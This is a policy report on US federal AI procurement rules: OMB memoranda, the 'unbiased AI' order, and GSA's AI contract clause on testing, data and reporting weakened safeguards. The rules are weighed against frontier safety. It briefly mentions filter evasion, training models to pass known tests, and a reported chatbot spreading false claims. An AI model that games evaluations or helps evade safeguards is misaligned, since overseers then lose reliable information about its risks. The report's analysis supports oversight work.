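The protections against dependence on one vendor, or "lock-in", include clear prices and licences, knowledge transfer to agency staff, and the ability to move data and models elsewhere. They could help an agency enforce a safety condition, because a developer that is easy to replace has more to lose by breaking its promises.

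The preference for American products gives developers no comparable reason to be careful. It does little to distinguish between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which are all American.

OMB made the changes partly to help agencies adopt useful AI faster. In M-25-21, it told them to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". A shorter list of contract terms also makes it easier for small companies to bid. OMB still encourages terms that an agency could use for safety. A contract can require the vendor to correct behaviour that the agency has defined as unacceptable, or to return to an earlier version if an update fails the agency's standards. An agency could use such a term to stop a model from helping with pathogens, but OMB does not suggest this use.

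### Did the memoranda reward safety?

M-24-18 rewarded safety to a small extent. When an agency chose between general-purpose models, it had to take steps to compare their "performance, cost, safety, security, and trustworthiness", so a safer model could have won some business. OMB also expected competition to lead vendors to reduce security and safety risks to offer a better product.

But the comparison was about how the models behaved "under reasonably expected usage conditions". For a tax office drafting letters, those conditions have little to do with pathogens or with how well a developer protects its weights. An agency could rate two chatbots equally safe for its staff even if one developer had tested thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and the other had barely tested for them. M-25-22 tells agencies to test proposed systems and look for new risks before choosing one, but it doesn't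 repeat the instruction to compare vendors' products on safety.

Both procurement memoranda suggest judging vendors by how they run their businesses, but the aim is to promote competition. OMB tells agencies they can give credit in evaluations to companies that avoid minimum-spend requirements or do not favour their own products over rivals'. These practices extend well beyond the software an agency is buying. OMB could have added independent safety audits or strong protection of model weights to the same list.

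OMB's 2024 and 2025 memoranda both named open-source licences for AI models as a practice that agencies could favour, which may work against frontier safety. Open models make it easier to change suppliers, and outsiders can inspect them. But a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, and users can remove the safeguards. An agency following this suggestion could give a better score to a developer that released a dangerous model's weights than to one that kept them secure.

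### Have agencies complied?

Most of the evidence so far concerns agencies' paperwork. After the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported on the outlet's enquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days.

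Some agencies reclassified tools, which can remove the need to comply. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy moved Oak Ridge National Laboratory's uses of two general-purpose Microsoft AI products, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, out of the high-impact category. That may well have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails isn't usually the main basis for an important decision. But it means the strictest federal rules may not apply to a powerful model when staff use it for office work, however dangerous the model could be in other uses.

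Waivers were rare. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the Trump administration had kept many of the Biden-era practices, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024. The change of memoranda alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the slow progress.

There is less evidence about the buying rules. OMB told agencies to update their policies for M-25-22 by December 29, 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). GAO then found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA, were not prepared to share what they had learned from buying AI, which OMB had asked agencies to do. Their policies did not require staff to collect those lessons. Officials said they had been left to work out AI purchasing on their own and wanted contract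 terms that other agencies had already vetted, according to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*.

The 44 contracts and agreements that GAO analysed dated from September 2018 to February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22, so they cannot show whether vendors now give agencies the access and information the memorandum calls for. GAO also did not assess whether developers had changed how they test or secure their models.

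### The short life of M-24-18

OMB rescinded and replaced M-24-18 on April 3, 2025, exactly six months after publishing it. President Trump had ordered OMB to revise the memorandum on January 23, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The rules for ordinary chatbot purchases did not take effect until March 23, so the red-teaming requirement was in force for those purchases for eleven days.

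It may never have been in force for them. GAO says a January 2025 executive order rescinded both 2024 memoranda, but OMB wrote in April that its new memorandum was rescinding M-24-18.

OMB withdrew the old terms immediately but applied the new ones only from September 30, so for almost six months neither set applied to new solicitations. GSA added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its catalogue in August, during that period. Agencies could still have asked for red-teaming results or incident reports, but no OMB memorandum on AI purchasing required them to.

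This history gives developers a reason to wait before spending money to comply with OMB's next such requirement. If a developer had assigned a team in October 2024 to produce red-teaming reports that an agency could reproduce, and the work had taken six months, the team would have finished just as the requirement disappeared. A rival that did nothing would have saved the money and probably lost no federal sales.

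The problem is smaller for work a developer would do anyway. A company that already red-teams its models under its own safety framework would only have to write up the results for the government. But less careful developers, whose conduct most needs to change, have the most to gain from waiting to see whether the requirement lasts.

Contracts can outlast the memoranda behind them. An incident-reporting term in a three-year contract signed in December 2024 would still have bound the vendor after April 2025 unless the agency waived it or changed the contract. But few agencies could have moved that quickly. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation can take two years to award. At that pace, OMB could issue a safety requirement and withdraw it before an agency awarded a contract that included it.

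The Advancing American AI Act directs OMB to make sure that AI contracts align with its guidance on agencies' use of AI, so a new administration cannot simply abandon the subject. But the administration can change most of what the guidance asks for, as OMB did again in M-26-04, a later memorandum on "unbiased" AI. A developer planning several years ahead would do best to invest in what both administrations wanted, such as keeping agency data out of its training runs and letting agencies test its models. It would have less reason to build a system for reporting biological tests or serious incidents to federal buyers unless Congress, its other customers or its own safety framework required one.

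## How was contract eligibility tied to "unbiased" AI?

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) only if its developer had followed two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. The principles have little to do with preventing severe harm, but a government-wide safety condition would need much the same procurement procedures.

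### The administration's reasons

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Executive Order 14319, gives three examples of AI behavior that Trump blamed on DEI. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

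This is a fairly good argument for a customer to make. An agency that wants a picture of the Founding Fathers for a museum leaflet cannot use an inaccurate one. The order is also on firmer legal ground than a condition on a company's general conduct, because it concerns a product's output.

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that the order also responded to concerns that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. Trump's neutrality principle named DEI as an example of an ideological dogma. OMB omitted the example when it restated the principle, so OMB's wording requires vendors to be neutral towards every ideology.

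### What vendors must disclose

Trump told OMB to avoid over-prescription and to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgements. A vendor could do this by disclosing test results, specifications or the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, accordingly built the rules around documents. He issued this memorandum, known as M-26-04, on December 11, three weeks after the deadline in the order. In every solicitation for a language model, an agency must now ask the vendor for:

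- an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, a summary that often covers how the developer trained the model, what risks it found, what it did about them and how the model scored on standard tests;
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

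These requirements are not very demanding. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that many developers already publish at least some of the required information, and that OMB had not banned any particular model.

An agency can ask for more information if it needs more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot. It can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and details of any changes a reseller has made. It can also ask whether any training took place abroad, and whether the developer modified the model to comply with another government's rules. OMB told agencies to limit these requests to matters directly relevant to the two principles and, where practicable, not to require vendors to hand over model weights or other sensitive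 technical data.

The rules cover any language model an agency buys, regardless of how its staff will use it. This includes models inside other software, as well as office chatbots, which usually fall outside OMB's rules for high-impact AI. The rules do not cover national security systems, models under free open-source licences, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Vought acknowledged that when an agency buys through a reseller, the information it can get depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate.

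Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a process for reporting outputs that violate the principles. New solicitations had to include the requirements immediately. Agencies were to add them to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend the contract. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) calls this a massive loophole because most leading developers already had federal contracts. xAI, for example, had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025.

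### The penalties

OMB told agencies to identify the relevant disclosure requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". If disclosure is material to eligibility, a vendor that refuses to provide the documents should not get the contract. If it is material to payment, an agency has grounds to stop paying, and a vendor that lies in the documents risks a False Claims Act case. OMB said this was meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Termination for default treats the vendor as having broken the contract, whereas an agency can terminate "for convenience" without accusing the vendor of anything.

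After *Escobar*, the label alone will not be enough to win a False Claims Act case. The government might prove that a developer invented the results of a bias test, but it would struggle to prove that a model described as neutral is not neutral, because there is no agreed way to measure neutrality.

Under Trump's order, if an agency terminates a contract because the vendor has not complied after a reasonable time to fix the problem, the vendor must pay the "decommissioning costs". OMB did not repeat this harsher remedy in the memorandum. Neither document defines these costs, but they would presumably include the cost of removing the model from the agency's systems.

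This remedy could matter a lot when a model is almost free. According to Hickok, xAI's deal priced Grok at 42 cents per agency. An agency could withhold only those 42 cents, but removing Grok from thousands of employees' computers could cost far more. A safety condition would have the same problem with cheap models and could use the same remedy.

### How agencies carried it out

The Department of the Interior acted before the deadline. *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026), a memorandum signed in January, told contracting officers to request enough information to judge whether a model complied and to put the principles into contracts. It provided no standard clause and referred staff to OMB's appendix, which leaves each contracting officer to turn the principles into contract terms.

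The Department of Energy acted on May 8, about two months late, but produced something much more detailed. Its acquisition letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), instructs the department's contracting officers and includes a full contract clause. Vendors must test their systems for ideological and demographic bias, using paired prompts where feasible, such as a request for a speech supporting a tax rise and another for a speech opposing it. They must check compliance every year, unless the government sets a different schedule, and correct any material bias at no extra cost. They must also give notice before making material changes, including changes to safety policies, that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the answers.

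If a vendor does not fix a violation in the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the service, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or seek termination. The clause omits the decommissioning charge Trump ordered.

The Energy Department's clause is stricter in one respect than OMB's neutrality principle, which a developer violates only if it *intentionally* builds in a hidden ideological judgement. Under the clause, a system must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. A developer could therefore break the rule by accident, perhaps because its training data leaned one way, and could not comply by disclosing the slant.

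But the department left out its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its laboratories. It said that applying the policy to research was too complex for now and promised further guidance. So two departments following the same memorandum set quite different requirements, and some of the government's most technically sophisticated AI users were exempt from the stricter set.

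There is little public evidence that developers changed their models to comply. Hickok wrote in March 2026 that xAI acknowledged political bias in Grok 4's model card but gave no meaningful detail about reducing it, and that Grok 4.1's card did not contain the word "bias". A coalition that included Hickok's organisation had warned OMB that buying Grok violated Trump's order. The coalition cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the Holocaust's death toll.

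Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet the administration kept expanding its use of Grok, according to Hickok. The government's version may behave differently from the public one, but outsiders cannot tell because they can see neither that version nor any government tests of it. Other developers watching this case would have had little reason to expect harsh treatment.

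### The trouble with measuring neutrality

In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three other advocacy organisations asked GSA to remove the principles from its draft AI clause. They argued that the draft used terms such as "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how a developer should achieve or measure them. The draft would also have let the government use its own tests to judge compliance. The groups feared that an administration could use this discretion to press developers to change their models for political ends. GSA later softened the wording of its clause.

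The two principles can also conflict. Suppose someone asks an Energy Department chatbot whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate. The truthful answer is yes, but that puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage, which the department's clause appears to forbid. Paired prompts can reveal that a model writes a better speech for one side than for the other, but they don't resolve this conflict, because treating both sides equally may be a mistake when a question has a factual answer.

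The administration could reply that the vagueness protects developers, because a precise federal test of neutrality would require officials to decide the correct answer to hundreds of political questions. Trump had also told OMB to give vendors latitude. That is a reasonable defence of disclosure, but a weaker one of terminating contracts under the same vague principles. A developer that cannot tell which answers will lose it a contract has an incentive to guess what officials want. If it uses the same model for the public, the guess may affect the answers everyone gets, which would make the speech problems discussed earlier much more likely.

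Hickok instead objects that vendors largely assess themselves. They supply their own test scores, can tune models to do well on popular tests, and receive users' complaints directly. The last point is only partly right, since OMB also requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report bad outputs. But M-26-04 does not require independent testing for bias. OMB's April 2025 memorandum still gives agencies the right to run their own tests, though they need staff who can do it.

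A safety condition would invite the same objections if it only required models to be "safe". Dangerous capabilities are probably easier to test for than neutrality, because experts can often agree on whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, though they would still need to agree on how much help is too much.

### Safety information in the same documents

Some of the documents that agencies collect to check for bias also contain information about severe risks.

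| Document or information | Must agencies request it? | What it could reveal about safety | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Whether the developer forbids uses such as making weapons | Whether the developer enforces the ban |
| Model, system or data card | Yes | Which dangerous capabilities the developer tested for, and its safeguards | Anything the developer chose not to publish |
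| Types of output that filters block | No | Whether the filters cover help with pathogens or hacking | How easily users get round them |
| Red-teaming | No | How the developer looks for failures | Tests for anything except bias, the only kind OMB mentions |
| Changes made to satisfy other governments | No | Measures adopted under foreign or US state AI laws | Precautions the developer took voluntarily |

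According to a footnote in M-26-04, agencies may also use the disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation lists relevant evaluation factors. An agency could therefore announce that it will score vendors on their testing for severe risks, using the system cards it already has to request. It could do this without a new OMB memorandum, but it would need a reason connected to the purchase and staff who could tell thorough testing from superficial testing.

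The Department of Energy has made this somewhat easier. Its vendors must describe, on request, the red-teaming they did before deployment, and the clause does not limit this to red-teaming for bias. This partly restores the red-teaming requirement that OMB dropped in April 2025. The department also tells its officials to include "risk mitigation capability" among their criteria for choosing a vendor. A contracting officer there who cares about biological risks can use at least these two provisions, but is not required to.

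### A second order, on contractors' conduct

Trump also used contract terms to pursue another priority in Executive Order 14398, the March 2026 order on contractors' DEI programmes. The order applies whatever the contractor sells, and it prescribes the exact clause agencies must use. Its text, the White House's *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*, defines the activities that contractors must disavow as disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity in areas such as hiring, promotion, dealings with suppliers, and access to training or mentoring.

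The contractor must also open its books and records to the agency on request and report subcontractors that may have broken the rule. If a subcontractor sues and disputes the clause's validity, the contractor must tell the agency. A contractor that violates the clause can lose the contract and become ineligible for others.

Unlike the AI order, this one expressly invokes the Procurement Act, and its reasoning closely follows the argument that succeeded in *Kahn*. Trump argued that discriminatory programmes shrink the pool of workers and increase staff turnover, and that contractors pass the resulting costs on to the government.

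With the wording already fixed, agencies moved fast. The officials who oversee the Federal Acquisition Regulation issued a standard clause, 52.222-90, within about three weeks, in *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14398, Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026). Agencies needed permission to depart from the clause's text. The clause covers commercial products, and contractors must pass it on to subcontractors working in the United States. GSA adopted it 25 days after Trump signed the order, on April 20 (Koses, *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations*, 2026). The health department followed on April 24 (HHS, *FAR Class Deviation 2025-10 Amendment 1*, 2026).

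Koses also told GSA's staff that one change to a government-wide contract would cover every existing and future order under it. GSA could likewise add a safety clause to the catalogue contracts for frontier chatbots without asking each agency to renegotiate.

The clause's demands for information took effect more slowly. Rhodes and colleagues said that agencies could not enforce all the reporting duties until OMB approved them under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits how much information the government can demand from the public. In the meantime, agencies could ask for existing records during individual investigations. A government-wide clause requiring developers to submit new safety reports would probably need the same approval.

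The DEI order is also a less useful precedent for company-wide safety conditions than it appears. Judge Adam Abelson, who declined to block it in October, read it as forbidding only intentional racial discrimination, which is already illegal. Federal law does not already require most frontier safety practices, so a safety clause would impose new duties. The order's contract clause also begins with "In connection with the performance of work under this contract". According to Wiessner, the challengers' lawyers said the ruling confirmed that the order applies only to that work. A safety clause with the same opening might cover the model an agency buys but not the developer's other models.

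### Quick to impose and easy to replace

Executive Order 14319 set a condition on how AI models behave, and the deadline for every covered agency came less than eight months after the president signed it, even though neutrality is hard to define. A president could probably move as quickly to require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities, at least for models the government buys. Enforcement would take longer, and the Energy Department's late start suggests that even the paperwork would be uneven.

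The content of such a condition depends on who is president. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it, and OMB could rewrite it sooner. A purchasing condition can even reverse completely, as hiring rules for contractors did. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to take affirmative action to hire minorities and women. It lasted almost sixty years, under presidents of both parties, until Trump repealed it with a new order. Some contractors that built programmes to satisfy the old order now have to check whether those programmes violate the new one.

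## What do GSA's government-wide deals and contract clause require?

In 2025 GSA negotiated deals that gave federal agencies the leading chatbots for a dollar or less. Its AI contract clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, requires vendors to protect the government's data, let agencies test their models, and report changes that materially weaken a model's safeguards. But GSA has not set a minimum standard for those safeguards, so a developer with weak ones can comply as easily as one with strong ones.

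### The OneGov deals

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google then priced Gemini at 47 cents per agency through 2026. In September 2025 xAI signed a 42-cent deal for Grok that runs until March 2027. GSA also made an arrangement with Meta, whose Llama models were already free to download.

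Safety practices seem to have had little effect on who got a deal. Four developers with different safety frameworks joined within about two months, at almost the same price. GSA's security condition for cloud services, FedRAMP authorisation, protects agencies' data but does not test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. OMB's 2025 buying rules did not yet apply to new solicitations when these companies signed.

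Anthropic is the only developer in the group that GSA has dropped from its catalogue. In early 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense over limits on the use of its model, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA's current buying page again directs agencies to a reseller for an Anthropic offer, alongside offers from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

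OpenAI's introductory year ended in August 2026, but GSA is still signing OneGov deals. The newest is with (US)AI, a small Maryland company that will give agencies discounts on software licences and pilots until September 30, 2028, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026).

### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on March 6, 2026. It planned to add the clause to the GSA Schedule in a routine update of the catalogue's terms. GSA (2026) accepted comments until April 3 but warned that it would not formally respond to them. Industry objected strongly, and GSA did not go ahead with that version.

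GSA published a second draft on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. In late September, it issued a third version as a class deviation, which let contracting officers use it immediately. Will reports that they may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule on November 6. A formal rulemaking is supposed to follow, with another round of public comment, but GSA has not said when.

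The clause changed a good deal between March and September.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Contracts for any AI capability | Language models that contractors supply or use under a contract | Language-model products the government buys, if they handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including foreign components | Screening of foreign ownership according to risk | Foreign-control terms, with exceptions for fully open models and open-source components |
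| Political content | Vendor must make "commercial efforts" to keep the AI neutral | Ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements | Vendor must make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies' models | Contractor answers for their compliance | Contractor must exercise due diligence over them | Contractor must use best efforts to vet subcontractors that handle government data |
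| Suspension by the government | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, if it broke the "unbiased AI" rules | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The narrower coverage makes little difference to frontier safety, because the issued clause still applies to chatbots, AI agents and office tools in which a language model is a material feature. It leaves out models that contractors use only internally, so it normally doesn't apply to a consulting firm that uses Claude to plan its staff rota. It does apply when an agency buys Claude for its own staff.

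GSA also addressed part of the reseller problem, in which a condition that binds Carahsoft might not bind OpenAI. The issued clause requires the contractor to pass the requirements on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a language model that processes government data. "Subcontractor" covers any supplier that handles such data in connection with the contract, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. OpenAI would presumably count as a subcontractor if its servers process the agency's prompts.

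### What became of "any lawful" use?

The most controversial part of the March draft was a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which contains the full draft, would also have barred the AI from refusing a request because of the contractor's or model developer's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any usage policy that conflicted with it.

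GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights. Developers prevent dangerous answers both by training the model to decline some requests and by running separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The March draft might have left trained refusals in place, since removing them could require retraining. But an agency could have demanded that a developer switch off its filters, because that does not require changing the weights.

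The government can reasonably object when a developer's filter blocks a vaccine researcher's lawful question, but an exception for that laboratory would solve the problem. The March draft would instead have removed the developer's discretion over every lawful request from any agency, including requests from staff with no need for such information. It would also have left fewer obstacles for someone who stole an employee's login.

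Vendors could still have bargained for some limits, because the March draft let the parties to an individual order revise the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals. But a developer would have had to negotiate this change with each agency separately, and an agency with several chatbots to choose from would have had little reason to agree.

In June, GSA issued a new draft that scaled back its March terms, including the licence. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the draft as a substantial revision, and the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the "narrower license grant". Neither Will's account of the issued clause nor Zava's later analysis of its terms, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), reports that GSA restored the March language.

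It is less clear how much freedom a vendor now has to refuse requests. The issued clause still overrides a contractor's policies and terms of service where they conflict with it. A vendor's ban on using the model for weapons research would therefore survive only if nothing in the clause contradicted it. A developer that wants to keep a filter in its government edition would be wise to get the agency's written agreement. Even then, the agency can suspend its use of the model if it dislikes the refusals.

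### Foreign and open models

OMB had told agencies to maximise their use of American AI. GSA went further in March and prohibited vendors from using AI systems that weren't American or that had components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, objected that even American companies use overseas developers, foreign training data and open-source components written by people around the world. The ban might have excluded every frontier model if read literally.

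By June GSA had moved to screening foreign ownership based on risk, which PSC also welcomed. The debate then shifted to open models. More than 75 comments arrived that summer, and Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, found that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft were particularly worried about third-party models. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Such a publisher could not fulfil the duties that the contractor was supposed to pass on, so its model would be excluded.

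Palantir, which sells software platforms that run other companies' models, objected from the opposite side, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. Both objections have some merit, because a platform company cannot retrain someone else's model, and the publisher of a free model has no contract under which anyone could pay or penalise it.

GSA largely adopted Nvidia's solution of tying obligations to the data, so subcontractors now have duties only if they handle government data. GSA also exempted some open models from the foreign-control terms that contractors must pass on. The exemption covers "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and datasets, but not models whose developers publish only the weights.

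This is sensible as data protection, but it leaves a gap in safety. If a contractor installs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never handles the agency's data, so it has no duties under the clause. It can publish a new model with hardly any safeguards without telling the agency, while a closed developer may have to report weakening a single filter. The contractor would still be responsible for the version it delivers.

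The open-model companies would dispute that closed models are safer. In a July letter cited by Nvidia, more than 230 companies, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, warned that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. That is true, and an agency can inspect open weights much more thoroughly than a service on someone else's servers. But neither point addresses the concern that people could download an open model to misuse it.

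### Who may look at government data?

Much of the clause, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", concerns data. In the March draft, the government owned everything its staff typed into a model and everything the model produced. Vendors could not use any of it to train or improve their AI for other customers. They had to keep it separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended.

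The issued clause also requires vendors to delete "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches" when a contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing, and to document the deletion. For example, if an agency pays for a version of a model trained on its case files, the vendor cannot keep that version by default.

Companies were worried about less obvious information, such as records of how an agency uses a chatbot. The number of words a model processes in a day reveals little, but a sudden rise in questions about one country's ports might reveal a lot. At a GSA listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who described "informal regulation by contract", proposed testing whether the information is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single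 record does. GSA adopted a very similar definition. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Tillipman was "obviously thrilled" but said much work remained on the tension between protecting data and keeping products useful.

Strict privacy can make it harder to catch misuse. Developers look for dangerous patterns in conversations, and sometimes a person has to read the flagged messages to decide whether a user is researching a vaccine or planning to poison someone. GSA's March draft required "eyes off" handling, which meant staff could read government data only where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and had to log each occasion. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that contractors often cannot stop a commercial AI provider from reviewing content. Under the issued clause, companies that provide security, maintenance and technical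 support can access the data, but only as far as the contract requires.

For most agencies this is a reasonable compromise, since federal employees are unlikely to be a major source of misuse and their work is often confidential. But a developer may learn less from its federal customers about how people get around its safeguards. If an intruder takes over an official's account and finds a new way to extract instructions for a weapon, the developer can investigate the incident but may not be allowed to use those conversations to train a better filter for everyone else.

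### Ideology and accuracy

The March draft copied the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into the contract and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It required vendors to make commercial efforts to comply. The June draft kept the principles, and contractors responded that they could not guarantee the neutrality of models they had not built.

In the issued version, GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgements. Vendors must instead use reasonable efforts to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman welcomed the change. She thought it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and as a contract term, although GSA still has to follow the president's order. Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles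 on request.

Advocacy groups were relieved but not satisfied. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that the shorter text left less opportunity for "political weaponization". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term GSA does not define. An official could call a view ideological and refuse to work with a company whose model expresses it. The same sentence of the clause gives the government the right to test for safety, which is also undefined.

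### When a developer weakens its safeguards

The part of the clause most relevant to frontier safety requires a contractor to notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints. The same duty applies if a change increases bias or makes the model less truthful or less capable. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the company evaluated it and any negative effects it found.

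The notice gives an agency information it would struggle to get itself. Its staff might use a chatbot for months without discovering that it had become more willing to help with a pathogen, because none of them would ask for that kind of help. If the agency's edition shares a model or a filter with the public chatbot, the notice could also alert the government to a danger in the public chatbot.

However, the notice may come late. As Zava points out, the seven-day deadline runs from the date the company identifies the change, so the notice is not an advance warning. If a developer adjusts its biology filter on November 2 and its testers discover on November 20 that more dangerous answers are getting through, the notice is due by November 27, when the weaker filter has been running for 25 days. A company that rarely tests its safeguards may never identify the problem, in which case no notice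 would be due.

The baseline is the developer's own previous safeguards. If one company's filter blocks 99% of dangerous biology questions in its tests, and the company loosens it slightly to 96% because it frustrates legitimate scientists, the company may have to notify the government. Another company whose filter has always blocked only 60% has nothing to report, although its model is far more dangerous. An official who saw only the notices could easily conclude that the first company's model was the more dangerous one.

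The company also has to judge what counts as "material". A fall of three percentage points, from 99% to 96%, means that four times as many dangerous questions get through. GSA has not set a threshold, so a cautious company will probably report such a change, while a less cautious one may decide that it isn't material.

A notice does not appear to trigger any automatic response. The agency can ask questions, run its own tests, suspend the model or do nothing. The developer does not need permission for the change and does not have to reverse it. Weakening a safeguard therefore does not violate the reporting duty if the company sends the notice on time.

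Failing to send a notice could trigger another deadline, because a contractor must tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. For example, if Carahsoft learned that OpenAI had concealed a major change to ChatGPT's safeguards, it would have to report that to the agency. This makes the reseller a possible source of information about the developer, although a reseller that depends on selling the product may not look hard for violations.

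GSA's March draft would also have required vendors to report confirmed or suspected security incidents within 72 hours and to give daily updates until they resolved them. It defined incidents as federal information-security law does, in terms of threats to information and computer systems. That definition would clearly have covered a hacker reading an agency's prompts, but not a member of the public using the same model to plan an attack.

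### Testing and suspension

Under the issued clause, the government can run automated tests on a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety", ideological content and any other factor it chooses, so it does not have to rely on what vendors report. The tests cover the system as government staff use it, including the government edition's filters and settings. This is better than testing a separate demonstration version, which might behave differently.

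The government therefore has a lot of freedom to set the standard for these tests. Under the March draft, it did not have to reveal its questions or methods to the vendor. Secrecy helps because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them, but it also means the developer may not know what result the government wants or why its model failed. For a test of dangerous biology questions, GSA could solve much of this problem by publishing the subjects and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. The terms Will and Zava describe include no pass mark.

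Automated tests would work better for some dangers than others. An agency could send a model several thousand questions about pathogens or hacking and count how many dangerous answers it gives. It would be harder to automate a study of whether the model helps novices complete weeks of laboratory work. Someone would also have to write the biology questions and judge the answers, and few purchasing offices employ anyone who can.

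GSA's March draft required vendors to provide the tools for automated testing, but the issued clause calls only for their best efforts, which is a slightly easier standard to meet. Zava recommends that buyers try the testing route during a pilot, before they depend on the product. That is good advice for agencies too, because a right to test is of little use if the vendor's system cannot accept the test.

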